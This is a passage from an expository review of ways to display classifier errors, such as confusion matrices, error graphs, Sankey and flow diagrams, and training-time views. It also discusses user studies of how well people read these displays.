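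Ren and colleagues demonstrate the display with two classifiers of handwritten digits. Both have an accuracy of 0.87, but the boxes show that their scores are distributed very differently. In the factory example, two damage classifiers could even have identical confusion matrices while one gave its correctly labelled cracks scores near 0.9 and the other gave them scores near 0.4. With four classes, 0.4 can be the highest score. The second classifier's correct labels would be less stable, since a slightly darker photograph might change them.

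In a controlled study, Ren and colleagues found that practitioners assessed performance significantly faster and more accurately with Squares than with a confusion matrix. This is stronger evidence than the scenarios and expert comments that support Blocks and *Neo*. But Squares changes the layout, adds scores and gives access to single cases, so the overall result does not show which of these changes helped. Squares also requires scores, and it is impractical for 1,000 classes because each class has its own column.

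Görtler and colleagues object instead that new displays take time to learn, while practitioners already know the matrix. They apply this objection to Squares and to earlier designs such as the confusion wheel, which shows class probabilities as histograms arranged in a circle (Alsallakh, Hanbury and colleagues, *Visual Methods for Analyzing Probabilistic Classification Data*). The objection is reasonable for a chart that people see once in a report, but weaker for a tool that someone uses every week, and the Squares study suggests that learning a new display can be worth the effort.

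### Drawing errors as a graph

With many classes, most of the matrix is empty, and a graph leaves out the empty cells. *The Confusion is Real* (Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues, 2026) presents GRAPHIC, a method that draws each class as a node and each kind of error as an arrow. It divides each row of the matrix by its total, removes the diagonal and uses the remaining values as the arrows' weights. In the factory's damage-type matrix, the arrow from crack to scratch would have a weight of 0.08, and the arrow from scratch to crack a weight of 0.04.

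GRAPHIC then looks for communities, which are groups of classes that the model confuses mostly with each other. It does this by maximising a quantity called modularity:

Q = (1/t) Σ [w_ij − out(i) × in(j) / t]

The sum runs over all pairs of classes in the same group. Here w_ij is the weight of the arrow from i to j, out(i) is the total weight leaving i, in(j) is the total weight arriving at j, and t is the total weight of all arrows. The subtracted term is the weight expected if the arrows connected classes at random but kept these totals. With cracks and scratches in one group and rust and stains in the other, 21 of the 22 errors stay within a group, compared with about 11 expected by chance. This gives Q = 0.45. Researchers commonly take values of Q above 0.3 as evidence of real structure.

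Fröhlich and colleagues applied the method to CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. In the trained network's graph, classes such as people and trees form their own communities. But in one of the network's earlier layers, a strong arrow runs from "flatfish" to "man", with no arrow back, because many of the flatfish photographs show anglers holding up their catch.

Confusion Graph, an older method that Jin and colleagues introduced in 2017, also finds communities of confused classes. It uses only each case's top few predictions, removes weak links and draws undirected links. Fröhlich and colleagues say it therefore misses the connection between flatfish and man. Averaging the two directions also makes a one-way error look weaker than it is.

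Only a network's final layer makes predictions, so to get a confusion matrix from an earlier layer, GRAPHIC records that layer's activations (the numbers it passes on) and trains a linear classifier on them, which assigns classes using weighted sums of those numbers. This works on very different kinds of network, and Fröhlich and colleagues test it on a convolutional network and a transformer. But it requires access to the network's internals, and the training takes hours for each layer. An analyst with only the predicted labels could still draw the graph for the final predictions, where the flatfish error is present but easier to overlook. The errors in an earlier layer are also errors of the added classifier, and later layers may correct them.

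Another community contains the classes man, woman, boy, girl and baby. Fröhlich and colleagues asked 31 people to label photographs from these classes to find out whether the labels were ambiguous. They showed some photographs more than once, and participants gave the same answer only 83% of the time. For one photograph of a boy, 71% of participants changed their answer. When participants checked their own answers, they found at most two slips per 100 images, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain the inconsistency.

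People and the network made broadly similar errors, though people made fewer. One notable difference was that the network often labelled women as girls, which people rarely did. Fröhlich and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned to associate women with bikinis, which many of the women in the photographs wear. So even in a community with ambiguous labels, some errors may come from the model.

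### Patterns that come from the method

Reordering algorithms arrange a matrix into blocks as far as possible, even when the errors are random. Thoma checked for this by applying the same reordering to the matrix of an invented 30-class classifier whose errors were evenly scattered. The result looked clearly different from the matrix of a real classifier, which had separate groups for animals and vehicles. This is some evidence that the groups were real, but the real matrix had only 10 classes, and the comparison was by eye. A stricter check would shuffle the real errors many times, reorder each shuffled matrix, and count how often the total f was as low as the real one.

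High modularity can also be misleading when there are few errors. If the damage-type classifier made only two errors, labelling one crack as a scratch and one rusty part as stained, the same two groups would have a modularity of 0.50. This is higher than the 0.45 from 22 errors, although two errors are very little evidence for the groups. Fröhlich and colleagues saw this when their transformer became almost perfect on its training data. Modularity was high, but the groups were no longer meaningful. Thoma similarly warns that reordering fails for classifiers that are very good or very bad.

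Fröhlich and colleagues tested groups chosen in advance more directly. They divided the CIFAR-100 classes into natural and man-made things, and found that the network's errors stayed within these groups far more than chance would predict. The effect almost disappeared when they assigned classes at random to groups of the same sizes, so it isn't just a result of having two large groups.

An order can also hide real groups. Alsallakh, Yan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Visualizing Classification Structure of Large-Scale Classifiers* that when classes are unbalanced, the common ones largely determine the order, so similarities between rare classes may never show up. They propose measuring the similarity of two classes by the correlation between their scores across all cases, including those the model classifies correctly. This method needs no correct labels, but it shows which classes the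 model treats as similar, not how often it confuses them.

Alsallakh and colleagues found a further limit of ordering when they studied a face classifier with 2,622 celebrities. Each class can occupy only one place in an order, so grouping by one feature may break up groups based on another. The ordering algorithm first separated men from women, which scattered the celebrities who usually wear glasses across the whole matrix. The researchers recovered the glasses group with a clustering method that lets groups overlap. To test whether the classifier relied on glasses, they collected new photographs of the same people without glasses. The scores dropped significantly, and the classifier often named the wrong person.

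## Trees and flow diagrams of the same counts

The counts in a confusion matrix don't have to sit in a grid. A frequency tree starts with all the cases, splits them by one label, and then splits each group by the other. If actual class comes first, Model A's tree is:

- 1,000 photographs
  - 100 actually damaged
    - 80 predicted damaged
    - 20 predicted sound
  - 900 actually sound
    - 90 predicted damaged
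    - 810 predicted sound

If predicted class comes first, the same photographs give a different tree:

- 1,000 photographs
  - 170 predicted damaged
    - 80 actually damaged
    - 90 actually sound
  - 830 predicted sound
    - 20 actually damaged
    - 810 actually sound

Both trees end in the four counts of the matrix. The first makes recall easy to read because the 80 detected parts are directly below the 100 damaged ones. The second does the same for precision, with the 80 directly below the 170 flagged parts. To get precision from the first tree, a reader has to find the 80 and the 90 on separate branches, add them, and divide 80 by the sum.

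Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, call two displays informationally equivalent if a reader could work out everything in one from the other. The displays are computationally equivalent only if, in addition, whatever is quick and easy to work out from one is also quick and easy to work out from the other. The matrix and the two trees are informationally equivalent but not computationally equivalent. Ease also depends on the reader. In their example, a chess expert sees an open line across the board where a beginner sees only empty squares.

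A tree can also split the cases by correctness first. In *Perspectives on the 2 × 2 Matrix*, Neth, Gradwohl and colleagues (2021) treat correctness as a third way to divide the cases, which brings the number of possible trees to six. Splitting Model A's photographs into 890 correct and 110 incorrect predictions makes accuracy easy to read. Neth and colleagues also warn that a tree imposes a hierarchy, so the second split can appear to depend on the first even when the two are independent.

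### Showing both directions at once

Binder, Krauss and Wiesner (2020) point out in *A New Visualization for Probabilistic Situations Containing Two Binary Events* that any two-by-two table contains eight shares like recall and precision, each a count divided by its row or column total, but a single tree has branches for only four of them. A double-tree shows all eight by placing a second tree upside down beneath the first, so that the two share the four counts in the middle. However, the total then appears twice and two branches cross.

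In Model A's double-tree, the branches to the 20 misses and the 90 false alarms would cross. Binder and colleagues warn that learners may mix up the numbers on such branches, which here would mean confusing the share of passed parts that are damaged (0.02) with the share of flagged parts that are sound (0.53). Their own design, the frequency net, avoids the crossing by placing the total in the centre, the group totals at the sides and the four counts in the corners.

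### How a Sankey diagram is built

A Sankey diagram draws each count as a band whose width is proportional to it. For a confusion matrix, the left column has a block for each actual class, the right column has one for each predicted class, and the bands run between them.

Suppose the chart uses 500 pixels of height for Model A's 1,000 photographs. The "actually damaged" block is 50 pixels tall and splits into a 40-pixel band for detected parts and a 10-pixel band for missed ones. The "actually sound" block splits into bands of 45 and 405 pixels. On the right, the 40-pixel and 45-pixel bands join to form the "predicted damaged" block.

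The band widths preserve the four counts and the totals for each class, since the bands exactly fill the blocks at both ends. Recall is the share of the damaged block on the left that goes to "predicted damaged", and precision is the share of the flagged block on the right that comes from damaged parts. A Sankey diagram therefore contains both trees. However, few readers could tell by eye that 40 pixels out of 85 is less than half, so the diagram still needs printed numbers.

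According to *MCbiF* (2025), a paper on the mathematics of clustering, a Sankey diagram is a tree only when its groupings are hierarchical, meaning that groups only split or only merge from one column to the next. Model A's diagram is not a tree, because each actual class splits and each predicted class draws from both actual classes.

### Too many bands, and bands too thin to see

A classifier with K classes needs up to K² bands, which is 4 for Model A and 100 for a ten-class classifier. Bands cross when their order on the left differs from their order on the right. With "damaged" at the top of both columns, Model A's misses cross its false alarms.

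Crossings between wide bands hide more than crossings between narrow ones. *Crossing Reduction of Sankey Diagram with Barycentre Ordering via Markov Chain* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019) therefore multiplies the widths of each crossing pair and adds up the products. With width measured in photographs, the total for Model A is 20 × 90 = 1,800. If the designer reversed the order of one column, the bands of correct predictions would cross instead, and the total would be 80 × 810 = 64,800.

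Class order matters here for much the same reason as in a matrix. For the factory's damage-type classifier, alphabetical order produces 10 crossings with a weighted total of 2,095. Placing scratch next to crack, as in the reordered matrix, leaves 2 crossings with a weighted total of 50. Finding the best order for a large diagram can take too long, as it can for a matrix. Li and colleagues' faster method moves each block towards the average position of the blocks it connects to, giving wider bands more weight. In one test, the method's weighted total was about 8% above the lowest possible.

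Reordering cannot help much if every kind of error occurs. With all K² bands present, the number of crossings is [K(K − 1)/2]² in any order, or 2,025 for ten classes, and the designer can choose only which bands cross. Arunkumar, Ginjpalli and Bryan (2021), in *Bayesian Modelling of Alluvial Diagram Complexity*, found that people answered questions less accurately as diagrams gained blocks, bands and crossings. (An alluvial diagram is a Sankey diagram arranged in columns.)

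Arunkumar and colleagues kept each band at least 10 pixels wide so that participants could tell the bands apart. The band for Model A's misses is barely that wide on the 500-pixel chart. If only 1 part in 1,000 were damaged, a test of 10,000 parts would include about 2 misses, and their band would be a tenth of a pixel wide. The designer could widen it, but then the widths would no longer be proportional to the counts. A 2 is as legible as an 8,991 in a matrix, so a matrix is the safer choice when the rarest error is also the most expensive.

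A Sankey diagram may also suggest movement through time. Designers typically use these diagrams for flows across time, according to *Association rules over time* (2020). In Model A's diagram, a reader might think the band from "damaged" to "sound" shows 20 parts that someone repaired, when it shows 20 parts that the inspector judged damaged and Model A labeled sound. Heading the columns "inspector's verdict" and "Model A's label" would make this mistake less likely.

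### Following cases through training

A neural network's predictions change during training. The network usually goes through its training data many times, and each pass is called an epoch. It may label a case correctly after one epoch and incorrectly after the next.

*InstanceFlow* (Pühringer, Hinterreiter and Streit, 2020) presents a tool that draws these changes as a Sankey diagram. Each column is an epoch, each block is a predicted class, and a band's width shows how many cases move from one class to another between epochs. The tool needs only the actual classes and the predictions after each epoch, but someone has to save those predictions (or copies of the model) during training.

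The bands alone don't identify the cases. If eight cracked parts move from "crack" to "scratch" after one epoch and eight move back after the next, they could be the same eight or eight others. InstanceFlow can therefore draw each case as a small rectangle and trace its path with a line. A linked table ranks the cases by three measures:

- The misclassification score is the share of epochs in which the prediction was wrong.
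- Variability is the number of different classes predicted for the case, divided by the number of classes available.
- Frequency is the share of steps between epochs at which the prediction changed.

Suppose the damage-type classifier labels two cracked parts over five epochs. The first part's labels are crack, crack, scratch, scratch, scratch, and the second's are crack, scratch, crack, scratch, scratch. Both parts have a misclassification score of 0.6 and a variability of 0.5. Frequency distinguishes them, at 0.25 for the first part, whose label changed once, and 0.75 for the second, whose label changed three times.

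In Pühringer and colleagues' example, a developer trains a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and notices that it confuses cars with trucks. Sorting the images by high misclassification score and low variability brings up old, bulky cars. Their traces show that the network labelled them correctly in early epochs and later switched to "truck", while it mislabelled many modern cars at first and then labelled them correctly from some point on. The developer hypothesizes that the network gradually learned features that favour modern cars.

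A matrix from the final epoch would show the confusion but not that the network had once classified these cars correctly. However, this is a scenario that the designers wrote, not a user study, and they do not report retraining the network to test the hypothesis. They also say that the full display gets cluttered with more than about 100 selected cases, and that data with about 15 or more classes would need a way to merge or select classes.

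### A confusion matrix with a time axis

ConfusionFlow, by Hinterreiter and colleagues, keeps the layout of the confusion matrix and puts a small chart of the count over time in each error cell. By default the chart is a strip whose brightness shows the count at each epoch, and users can switch to a line. Several models can share a cell, with one strip each. Class names replace the correct predictions on the diagonal, and an extra row and column show each class's total false positives and false negatives.

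ConfusionFlow has no crossing bands, and its logarithmic scale makes rare errors easier to see. A Sankey diagram can't use a logarithmic scale, because the heights of its bands have to add up to the height of their block. But ConfusionFlow shows only counts, so readers can't tell whether the same cases are wrong each time.

Researchers working with the designers used ConfusionFlow to study active learning, in which an algorithm or a person chooses which examples to label next. They compared three strategies on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and treated each newly labelled example as one step in time:

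| Strategy | How it chooses the next example | Accuracy after 50 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Uses the correct labels, as a theoretical upper limit | Almost 80% |
| Smallest Margin | Picks the example the classifier is least sure about | Almost 60% |
| Dense Areas First | Picks from crowded regions of the data, as people tend to | Almost 55% |

The last two strategies had similar accuracy curves, but the cells of the matrix showed different errors. Under Smallest Margin, the classifier confused 8 with almost every other digit. Under Dense Areas First, confusion between 7 and 9 increased as labelling went on. The two strategies also differed sharply on 4 and 9. The researchers took this as support for their view that the strategies have complementary strengths.

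ConfusionFlow also helped them trace a temporary fall in the Greedy strategy's accuracy. After ten labels the classifier had seen each digit once, and the eleventh made the training set unbalanced. The fall coincided with more confusion among 0, 4 and 9. Hinterreiter and colleagues say that only repeated experiments can show whether those digits matter, and the same caution seems sensible for the other patterns.

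Hinterreiter and colleagues used the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 to test how many classes ConfusionFlow can handle. They first selected the classes with the worst scores or the largest confusions, then merged all 100 into the data set's 20 predefined groups. They concluded that ConfusionFlow works well up to about 15 classes and remains usable up to about 20. Most public data sets fall within that range. In one online repository, 368 of the 434 data sets with more than two classes had fewer than 15.

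Merging the classes produced a misleading result. The network could not tell types of tree apart even on its training data, so the group of trees seemed to escape overfitting, in which a model does better on its training data than on new data. Looking at individual vehicle classes was more informative. The network confused streetcars more with buses, which belong to another group, than with the vehicles in their own. After too much training, it also began to label some tractors and buses as rockets, a change that would have been hard to spot in a single matrix.

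### Comparing wrong reasoning with a reference

*VeriLLMed* (Xiang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses a Sankey layout to compare a large language model's reasoning with reference reasoning on multiple-choice questions about medical diagnosis. The model gives its answer along with the path of medical concepts that leads to it. The tool then builds reference paths to the correct diagnosis from a knowledge graph, a database of diseases, symptoms and the links between them.

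Comparing the paths reveals three types of error. In a missing error, the model omits a concept that supports the correct diagnosis but not the diagnosis it chose. In a relation error, the model steps between two concepts that the graph does not connect. In a branch error, the model follows a connection in the graph from a concept that can lead to the correct diagnosis to one that cannot.

For relation and branch errors, the Sankey view shows a chosen concept on the left, the model's wrong next steps in the middle and the corresponding reference steps on the right. Wider bands represent steps that occur in more cases. When the concept is itching, the middle column contains mostly infections and skin disorders, while the right column contains mostly autoimmune and other chronic diseases. The middle and right columns compare the model's steps with the reference steps, so a reader who took them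 for a sequence might wrongly think that the model had corrected itself.

Xiang and colleagues considered a symmetrical layout with the chosen concept in the centre, the wrong steps on one side and the reference steps on the other. They rejected it because users struggled to work out which wrong step to compare with which reference step. For another view, which shows the paths around several concepts, they rejected a matrix because it took up too much space and made the correct and incorrect next steps hard to compare.

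Two experts who had helped design the tool tried it on 530 questions, of which the model GPT-5-mini answered 81.5% correctly. One noticed that the model tended to overlook fever as a clue to diseases other than infections, and the other noticed the same pattern with itching. Each then added a few relevant worked examples to the model's instructions. Accuracy rose to 84.3% for the first expert and 85.5% for the second.

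Xiang and colleagues say that these were not controlled studies of effectiveness. In the fever case, all eight wrong answers that fitted the pattern became correct, but the overall gain was about 15 questions, so nearly half of it came from other questions. Without a run that used unrelated examples, it's hard to tell how much diagnosing the error contributed.

Six outside experts also tried the tool and agreed that it suited their work better than reading wrong answers one by one. They mentioned the Sankey view most often as particularly useful. These are opinions from short sessions, and the interviews did not measure whether the experts found more errors or judged them more accurately. The reference paths can also be wrong. If the knowledge graph lacks a real medical link, the tool counts a sound step as a relation error.

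## How people read matrices, trees, flow charts and bars

A matrix, a tree and a flow diagram can all show the same four counts, so the choice between them depends largely on which one people read most accurately. Anyone who already knows what a false positive is will find this hard to judge, so Shen, Jin and colleagues tested several displays on people who had never seen or heard of a confusion matrix (*Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding*, 2020).

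Shen and colleagues used the example of COMPAS, an algorithm that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. It gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10, and the researchers counted scores above 4 as a prediction of high risk. The actual class was whether police arrested the person for another crime within two years of release. The data came from Broward County, Florida, and participants saw the results for two groups of defendants.

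### What people find hard about a confusion matrix

Shen and colleagues began by interviewing seven people from non-technical university courses and surveying 102 online workers. Everyone answered questions about a standard matrix, with terms such as "false positive" in its cells, and then described what had made it difficult. The answers fell into four groups:

| Difficulty | Interviews (of 7) | Survey (of 102) |
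|---|---|---|
| Technical terms | 7 | 98% |
| Direction of reading | 4 | 54% |
| Layers of categories | 4 | 45% |
| Comparing quantities | 1 | 10% |

The terms caused trouble because "positive" could refer to either the prediction or the outcome. One interviewee wondered whether it meant "high risk" or "re-offended". People who struggled with direction couldn't tell which category the cases started in and which they ended up in. With layers, people confused part of a category with the whole. When asked how many defendants were labelled high risk and re-offended, one interviewee added up everyone labelled high risk. The same mistake with Model A would give a count of 170 detected damaged parts instead of 80.

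Everyone in this first study saw the technical terms, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected how people perceived the other difficulties. A reader who doesn't know what "positive" means will probably find the rows and columns confusing too.

A design workshop then produced about 20 sketches, which the team narrowed to four displays, each aimed at one difficulty. The first kept the matrix but replaced the technical terms with plain labels such as "labeled high risk" and "re-offended". The other three used the same labels in a flow chart to show direction, a tree to separate the layers, and a bar chart to show quantities.

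### Plain labels helped more than new layouts

In the main experiment, 483 people each saw one of five displays (the standard matrix or one of the four alternatives) and answered 11 questions. Four questions asked for a single count, such as the number of defendants labelled high risk who did not re-offend. Four asked for comparisons or percentages. The last three asked how likely the algorithm is to label a new defendant high risk when the participant already knows that the defendant will not re-offend. A similar question for the factory is how likely Model A is to flag a new part that is known to be sound.

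These are the average numbers of correct answers, along with how far people agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that their display was easy to understand. The last three rows come from adding the reported differences to the scores for the plain-label matrix:

| Display | Counts (of 4) | Comparisons (of 4) | New cases (of 3) | Total (of 11) | Felt easy (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix, technical terms | 2.75 | 2.63 | 1.27 | 6.65 | 2.91 |
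| Matrix, plain labels | 3.58 | 2.86 | 1.74 | 8.18 | 5.12 |
| Tree | 3.51 | 2.89 | 1.80 | 8.20 | 5.05 |
| Bar chart | 3.44 | 3.11 | 2.02 | 8.57 | 4.94 |
| Flow chart | 3.68 | 3.16 | 2.07 | 8.91 | 4.76 |

Switching to plain labels added about 1.5 correct answers (standard error 0.35), a gain very unlikely to be due to chance. It also made the matrix feel much easier. People found counts far more reliably with plain labels, but their small improvement on the comparison questions was not statistically significant.

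The evidence for the new layouts is much weaker. Compared with the plain-label matrix, the flow chart added 0.73 correct answers, the bar chart 0.39 and the tree 0.02, with standard errors of 0.33 or 0.34. Only the flow chart's overall gain was significant at the 0.05 level.

Even that result isn't statistically significant after correcting for three comparisons. The flow chart's gain is 2.2 times its standard error, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.03. Running three tests raises the chance of a lucky result, so the Bonferroni correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by three, to 0.017. Dunnett's test, which suits experiments that compare several treatments with one baseline, is less strict but still requires a gain of about 2.35 standard errors. The data are compatible with anything from almost no gain to about 1.4 extra correct answers, so the flow chart may well help, but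 the benefit isn't established.

The bar chart's gain on questions about new cases is even less certain. Shen and colleagues report it as significant, but the published figures, 0.28 with a standard error of 0.15, are borderline. It is also one of nine comparisons between a layout and the matrix at a particular level of question. The flow chart did slightly better than the tree in a direct comparison and did not differ significantly from the bar chart.

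### Which way the arrows point

Shen and colleagues suggest that the flow chart helped because it showed readers which direction to read. The study's questions make this plausible explanation less convincing. Both the flow chart and the tree started with the predicted class and led to the actual one. Five of the 11 questions depended on a percentage or a likelihood, and four of these started from the actual class, as in "among people who did not re-offend, what percentage were labeled as high risk?" Readers using the flow chart had to read against the arrows to answer those four.

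The tree's result may therefore not generalize to other trees. As with Model A's two trees, the order of the splits determines which percentages are easy to read. Shen and colleagues tested only a tree that split first by predicted class, and one that split first by actual class might have done better on most of the percentage questions.

The flow chart also used arrows instead of the proportional bands of a Sankey diagram, so the experiment doesn't show whether bands would help people compare quantities or distract them from the direction. The experiment covered only two classes, so its result may not hold for a flow chart with many more arrows.

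Participants found none of the new layouts easier than the plain-label matrix. The flow chart had the lowest rating of the four alternatives, although the difference from the matrix could be due to chance. Some participants said the new displays were unfamiliar, and one would have preferred a table. This partly supports Görtler and colleagues' view that people are better off with the matrix they know. But these participants had seen only ordinary tables, never a confusion matrix, and they answered at least as many questions correctly with the unfamiliar displays.

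Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment directly. The closest follow-up, *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022), used adapted versions of the flow chart and the bar chart to find out which errors people would rather avoid. Ten people were shown two cancer classifiers at a time and chose the one they preferred. All the classifiers came from one model that the researchers had trained on real patient data, and they differed only in the threshold for predicting cancer. Each choice determined the next pair, until the system had estimated how much more the person valued detecting a cancer than correctly clearing a healthy patient. The estimates ranged from about 2 to about 30 times as much.

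Before making these choices, participants practised with questions like those in the earlier experiment, and they were uncomfortable with the ones about new cases. Ali and colleagues suspect this was because the flow chart ran in the opposite direction to the questions, and recommend reversing it. After a few rounds, participants tended to ignore the bars and look only at the flow charts. They also asked for rates, such as the share of cancers detected, alongside the counts.

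In 15 further comparisons, the estimates predicted at least 87% of choices for each of nine participants and 73% for the tenth. However, there was no baseline, and anyone who always preferred the classifier that missed fewer cancers would also be easy to predict. The study is too small to settle whether flow charts improve accuracy, and it didn't include a matrix for comparison. Its most useful result for designers is the problem with direction, which they could test by giving two groups the same flow chart with the arrows reversed for one group.

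### Bars on either side of a line

Beauxis-Aussalet, van Doorn and Hardman, in *Supporting End-User Understanding of Classification Errors*, used bars to show direction as well as quantity. Their display, Classee, has a horizontal zero line, with the model's flagged cases above it and the cases it passes below. For Model A, the bar for the 100 damaged parts shows 80 above the line and 20 below, and the bar for the 900 sound parts shows 90 above and 810 below.

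The reader judges recall by comparing the two pieces of the first bar, and precision by comparing the two pieces above the line, where the 90 false alarms clearly outnumber the 80 detected parts. Colour also separates actual positives (blue and red) from actual negatives (black and grey). The display needs only the actual and predicted classes, but it shares a weakness with the Sankey diagram. The true negatives need so much space that the misses would take up only 11 pixels of a chart 500 pixels high.

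When there are more than two classes, Classee leaves out the true negatives and gives each class a single bar. Every error then appears twice. In the damage-type example, the 8 cracks labelled as scratches would appear below the line for "crack", the true class, and above the line for "scratch", the predicted class. Selecting a class highlights the matching pieces.

Beauxis-Aussalet and colleagues compared Classee with confusion matrices and with ROC curves. A ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate, with one point for each threshold. At its current threshold, Model A has a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.10. The curve doesn't show class sizes, so Model A's point would be the same in the factory's balanced test, even though precision is much higher there.

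The study had 18 participants: six who worked with machine learning, six with a mathematical background but no machine learning, and six with neither. Each person used one display, so there were only two people for each combination of display and background. After a tutorial, they worked through 15 tasks while thinking aloud. The first six tasks involved two classes and five possible thresholds. For example, participants had to find the threshold with the most false positives or choose a suitable one for detecting cancer cells. The other nine involved five classes. In some of these, participants had to decide whether counting the predictions would overestimate the size of a class, as it would for Model A, which flags 170 parts when only 100 are damaged.

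Twelve of the 18 people had difficulty with the terms, including some who worked with machine learning. Ten had trouble with the direction of errors, for instance mixing up false positives and false negatives. Five of the six people who used the matrix confused these two errors because they lost track of what the rows and columns meant. The rows and columns had the same class names, and the large headings above them didn't prevent the confusion. Some people, including two who worked with machine learning, read only along the rows or only down the columns, so they missed half of a class's errors.

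Beauxis-Aussalet and colleagues suggest that every label say whether the class is actual or predicted, with "Actual Class A" on a row and "Classified as Class A" on a column. One participant suggested an animated arrow from the actual class to the predicted one, much like the flow chart that others had designed for the same problem.

People made different mistakes with ROC curves. All but one of those who used them had to look up the formulas repeatedly, and some mistook recall for precision because they divided by the wrong total. The curve doesn't show which classes the model confused with each other, so participants couldn't use it to answer one of the tasks. Some noticed that this information was missing, but others answered anyway.

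Participants also found the two-class tasks harder when the questions described a real application, even though the data and the correct answers were the same. The displays kept the technical terms while the questions used everyday ones, so people had to translate between them. They had to work out, for example, that an intruder whom a security system lets in is a false positive. This result is compatible with the finding that plain labels help, because Shen and colleagues had put the everyday terms in the display itself.

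Later in the five-class part, wrong answers became rare with Classee but remained common with the other two displays. Most participants preferred Classee when they saw all three displays afterwards. But of the six machine-learning practitioners, the four who had not used Classee for the tasks either preferred the display they already knew or wanted to combine Classee with the matrix.

Each combination had only two people, so one unusual participant could change these results, and Beauxis-Aussalet and colleagues warn against generalising from the scores. They also compared their own design with displays that could have been designed better. In the two-class part, the "matrix" was a table with one row for each threshold, and its colours made differences within a column hard to see. The study is more useful as a record of the mistakes people make, several of which match what the 109 people in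 the interviews and survey had reported about the standard matrix.

The two studies do not show whether bars are generally better than a matrix. Shen and colleagues tested a bar chart meant to clarify quantities, while Classee also uses position to separate the predicted classes. Shen and colleagues also gave their participants no tutorial. *Squares* did better than a matrix in its own controlled study, but the participants were practitioners rather than members of the public.

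### What research on medical tests adds

Psychologists have studied a closely related problem for decades, usually with a medical example. Suppose 1% of women who attend a screening have breast cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers but gives a positive result to 9.6% of women without cancer. The probability that a woman with a positive result has cancer is the test's precision, which is 7.8% by the formula used for Model A. According to Neth and colleagues, most people without training guess around 70% or 80%, which suggests that they confuse precision with recall.

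The problem is easier in natural frequencies, which are counts from a single population. Out of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer, and 80 of these test positive. Of the other 9,900, 950 also test positive. So 80 of the 1,030 women who test positive have cancer.

Binder, Krauss and Bruckmaier (2015), in *Effects of visualizing statistical information*, tested whether drawings help as well. They gave 259 German secondary-school students two such problems, one in probabilities and one in counts. Some students also received a two-by-two table or a tree containing the numbers. The percentages of correct answers were:

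| | Probabilities | Counts |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 2% | 26% |
| Text with a table or tree | 6% | 51% |

The drawings helped mainly when they contained counts. Binder and colleagues found no significant difference between tables and trees, even though the students knew two-by-two tables from school and had never been taught trees with counts. In the recidivism experiment, the tree and the plain-label matrix also had almost the same score.

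Other experiments broadly agree that counts are easier, but they differ on whether tables and trees help when they contain probabilities. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* reviews earlier studies and concludes that they do not. But in *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*, 22% of answers were correct with a probability tree, compared with 6% with text. With counts, a tree raised the share of correct answers from 42% to 60% and cut the median time from 4 minutes 36 seconds to 2 minutes 56 seconds.

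Small changes to a tree may also matter. *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* covers a harder problem involving the results of two medical tests. Students did best, with 67% correct, when the researchers highlighted the two relevant branches of a tree that showed counts. For Model A's precision, the designer could highlight the branches that end in 80 and 90.

Another simple aid is to give the total the reader must divide by. Neth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which about 4% of people solved the cancer problem when it was stated in probabilities, 24% when it was stated in natural frequencies, and 36% when the text directly stated how many women test positive and how many of them have cancer. The factory's matrix could similarly show the total of 170 below the "predicted damaged" column, so the reader doesn't have to add 80 and 90.

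These findings apply to confusion matrices more closely than most psychology findings do, because working out a classifier's precision is mathematically the same problem as the one in the experiments. When a matrix shows counts, readers also don't have to convert probabilities into counts, which is difficult. They do have to with a row-normalised matrix, which is a good reason to print the counts next to the shares.

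But participants in the medical studies have to find only a single number, while an analyst examining a classifier may need to compare two models, look through ten classes or decide which error to fix first. Success also varies a lot between people. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* lists several kinds of drawing that have improved performance, with at least one study as an exception, and notes that skill with numbers, graphs and spatial tasks affects the results. Results from students in an academic-track school may therefore not be a good guide to how factory managers would perform.

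Neth and colleagues offer a theory of why no single display is best for every task. They call a display transparent for a task if it makes explicit the perspective the task requires. To understand precision, for example, the reader has to see the 80 detected parts as a share of the 170 flagged ones. A bar labelled "0.47" would show Model A's precision but not the counts it came from, so it would not be transparent.

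The theory also helps explain why even a two-by-two matrix confuses people. You can swap its rows and columns, and put the categories in each in either order, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 layouts of the same counts. Different fields also use different names for the same quantity. For example, recall is called "sensitivity" in medicine, and precision is called "positive predictive value". The theory predicts that a tree or flow chart should work best when its first split matches the group that the question asks about, but Neth and colleagues didn't test the theory in an experiment.

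### A bad chart or missing knowledge?

People may misread a display because of its design or because they lack knowledge it requires. In *Model Literacy*, Xia, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose testing this knowledge separately. They use "model literacy" to mean understanding how a method of analysis works and how to interpret its output, as distinct from being able to read the chart.

In one study, 44 university students answered questions about scatterplots of wine data. Two methods, PCA and t-SNE, had reduced several measurements of each wine to a position on the plot. PCA does this with weighted sums of the measurements, while t-SNE is designed to keep similar wines close together but may distort larger distances. Some questions only required reading a scatterplot, some were about how PCA or t-SNE works, and the rest required both skills.

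The students got 97% of the chart-reading questions right, so they could clearly read a scatterplot. But they got only 68% of the questions about PCA and 71% of those about t-SNE right. On the combined questions, they scored 58% for PCA and 57% for t-SNE. Students who knew more about a method tended to do better on its combined questions, with a correlation of 0.65 for PCA and 0.45 for t-SNE. If the study had included only the combined questions, its readers might have blamed the scatterplot for mistakes that came from not understanding the method.

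The correlations don't prove that knowing the methods caused the better results, because generally able or careful students might do well on both kinds of question. Each knowledge test had only five questions, and those on PCA were not very consistent with each other. The knowledge questions also came first, which could have reminded students of what they needed for the combined ones. Neither PCA nor t-SNE is a classifier, so Xia and colleagues provide a method for studying confusion matrices but no direct evidence about them.

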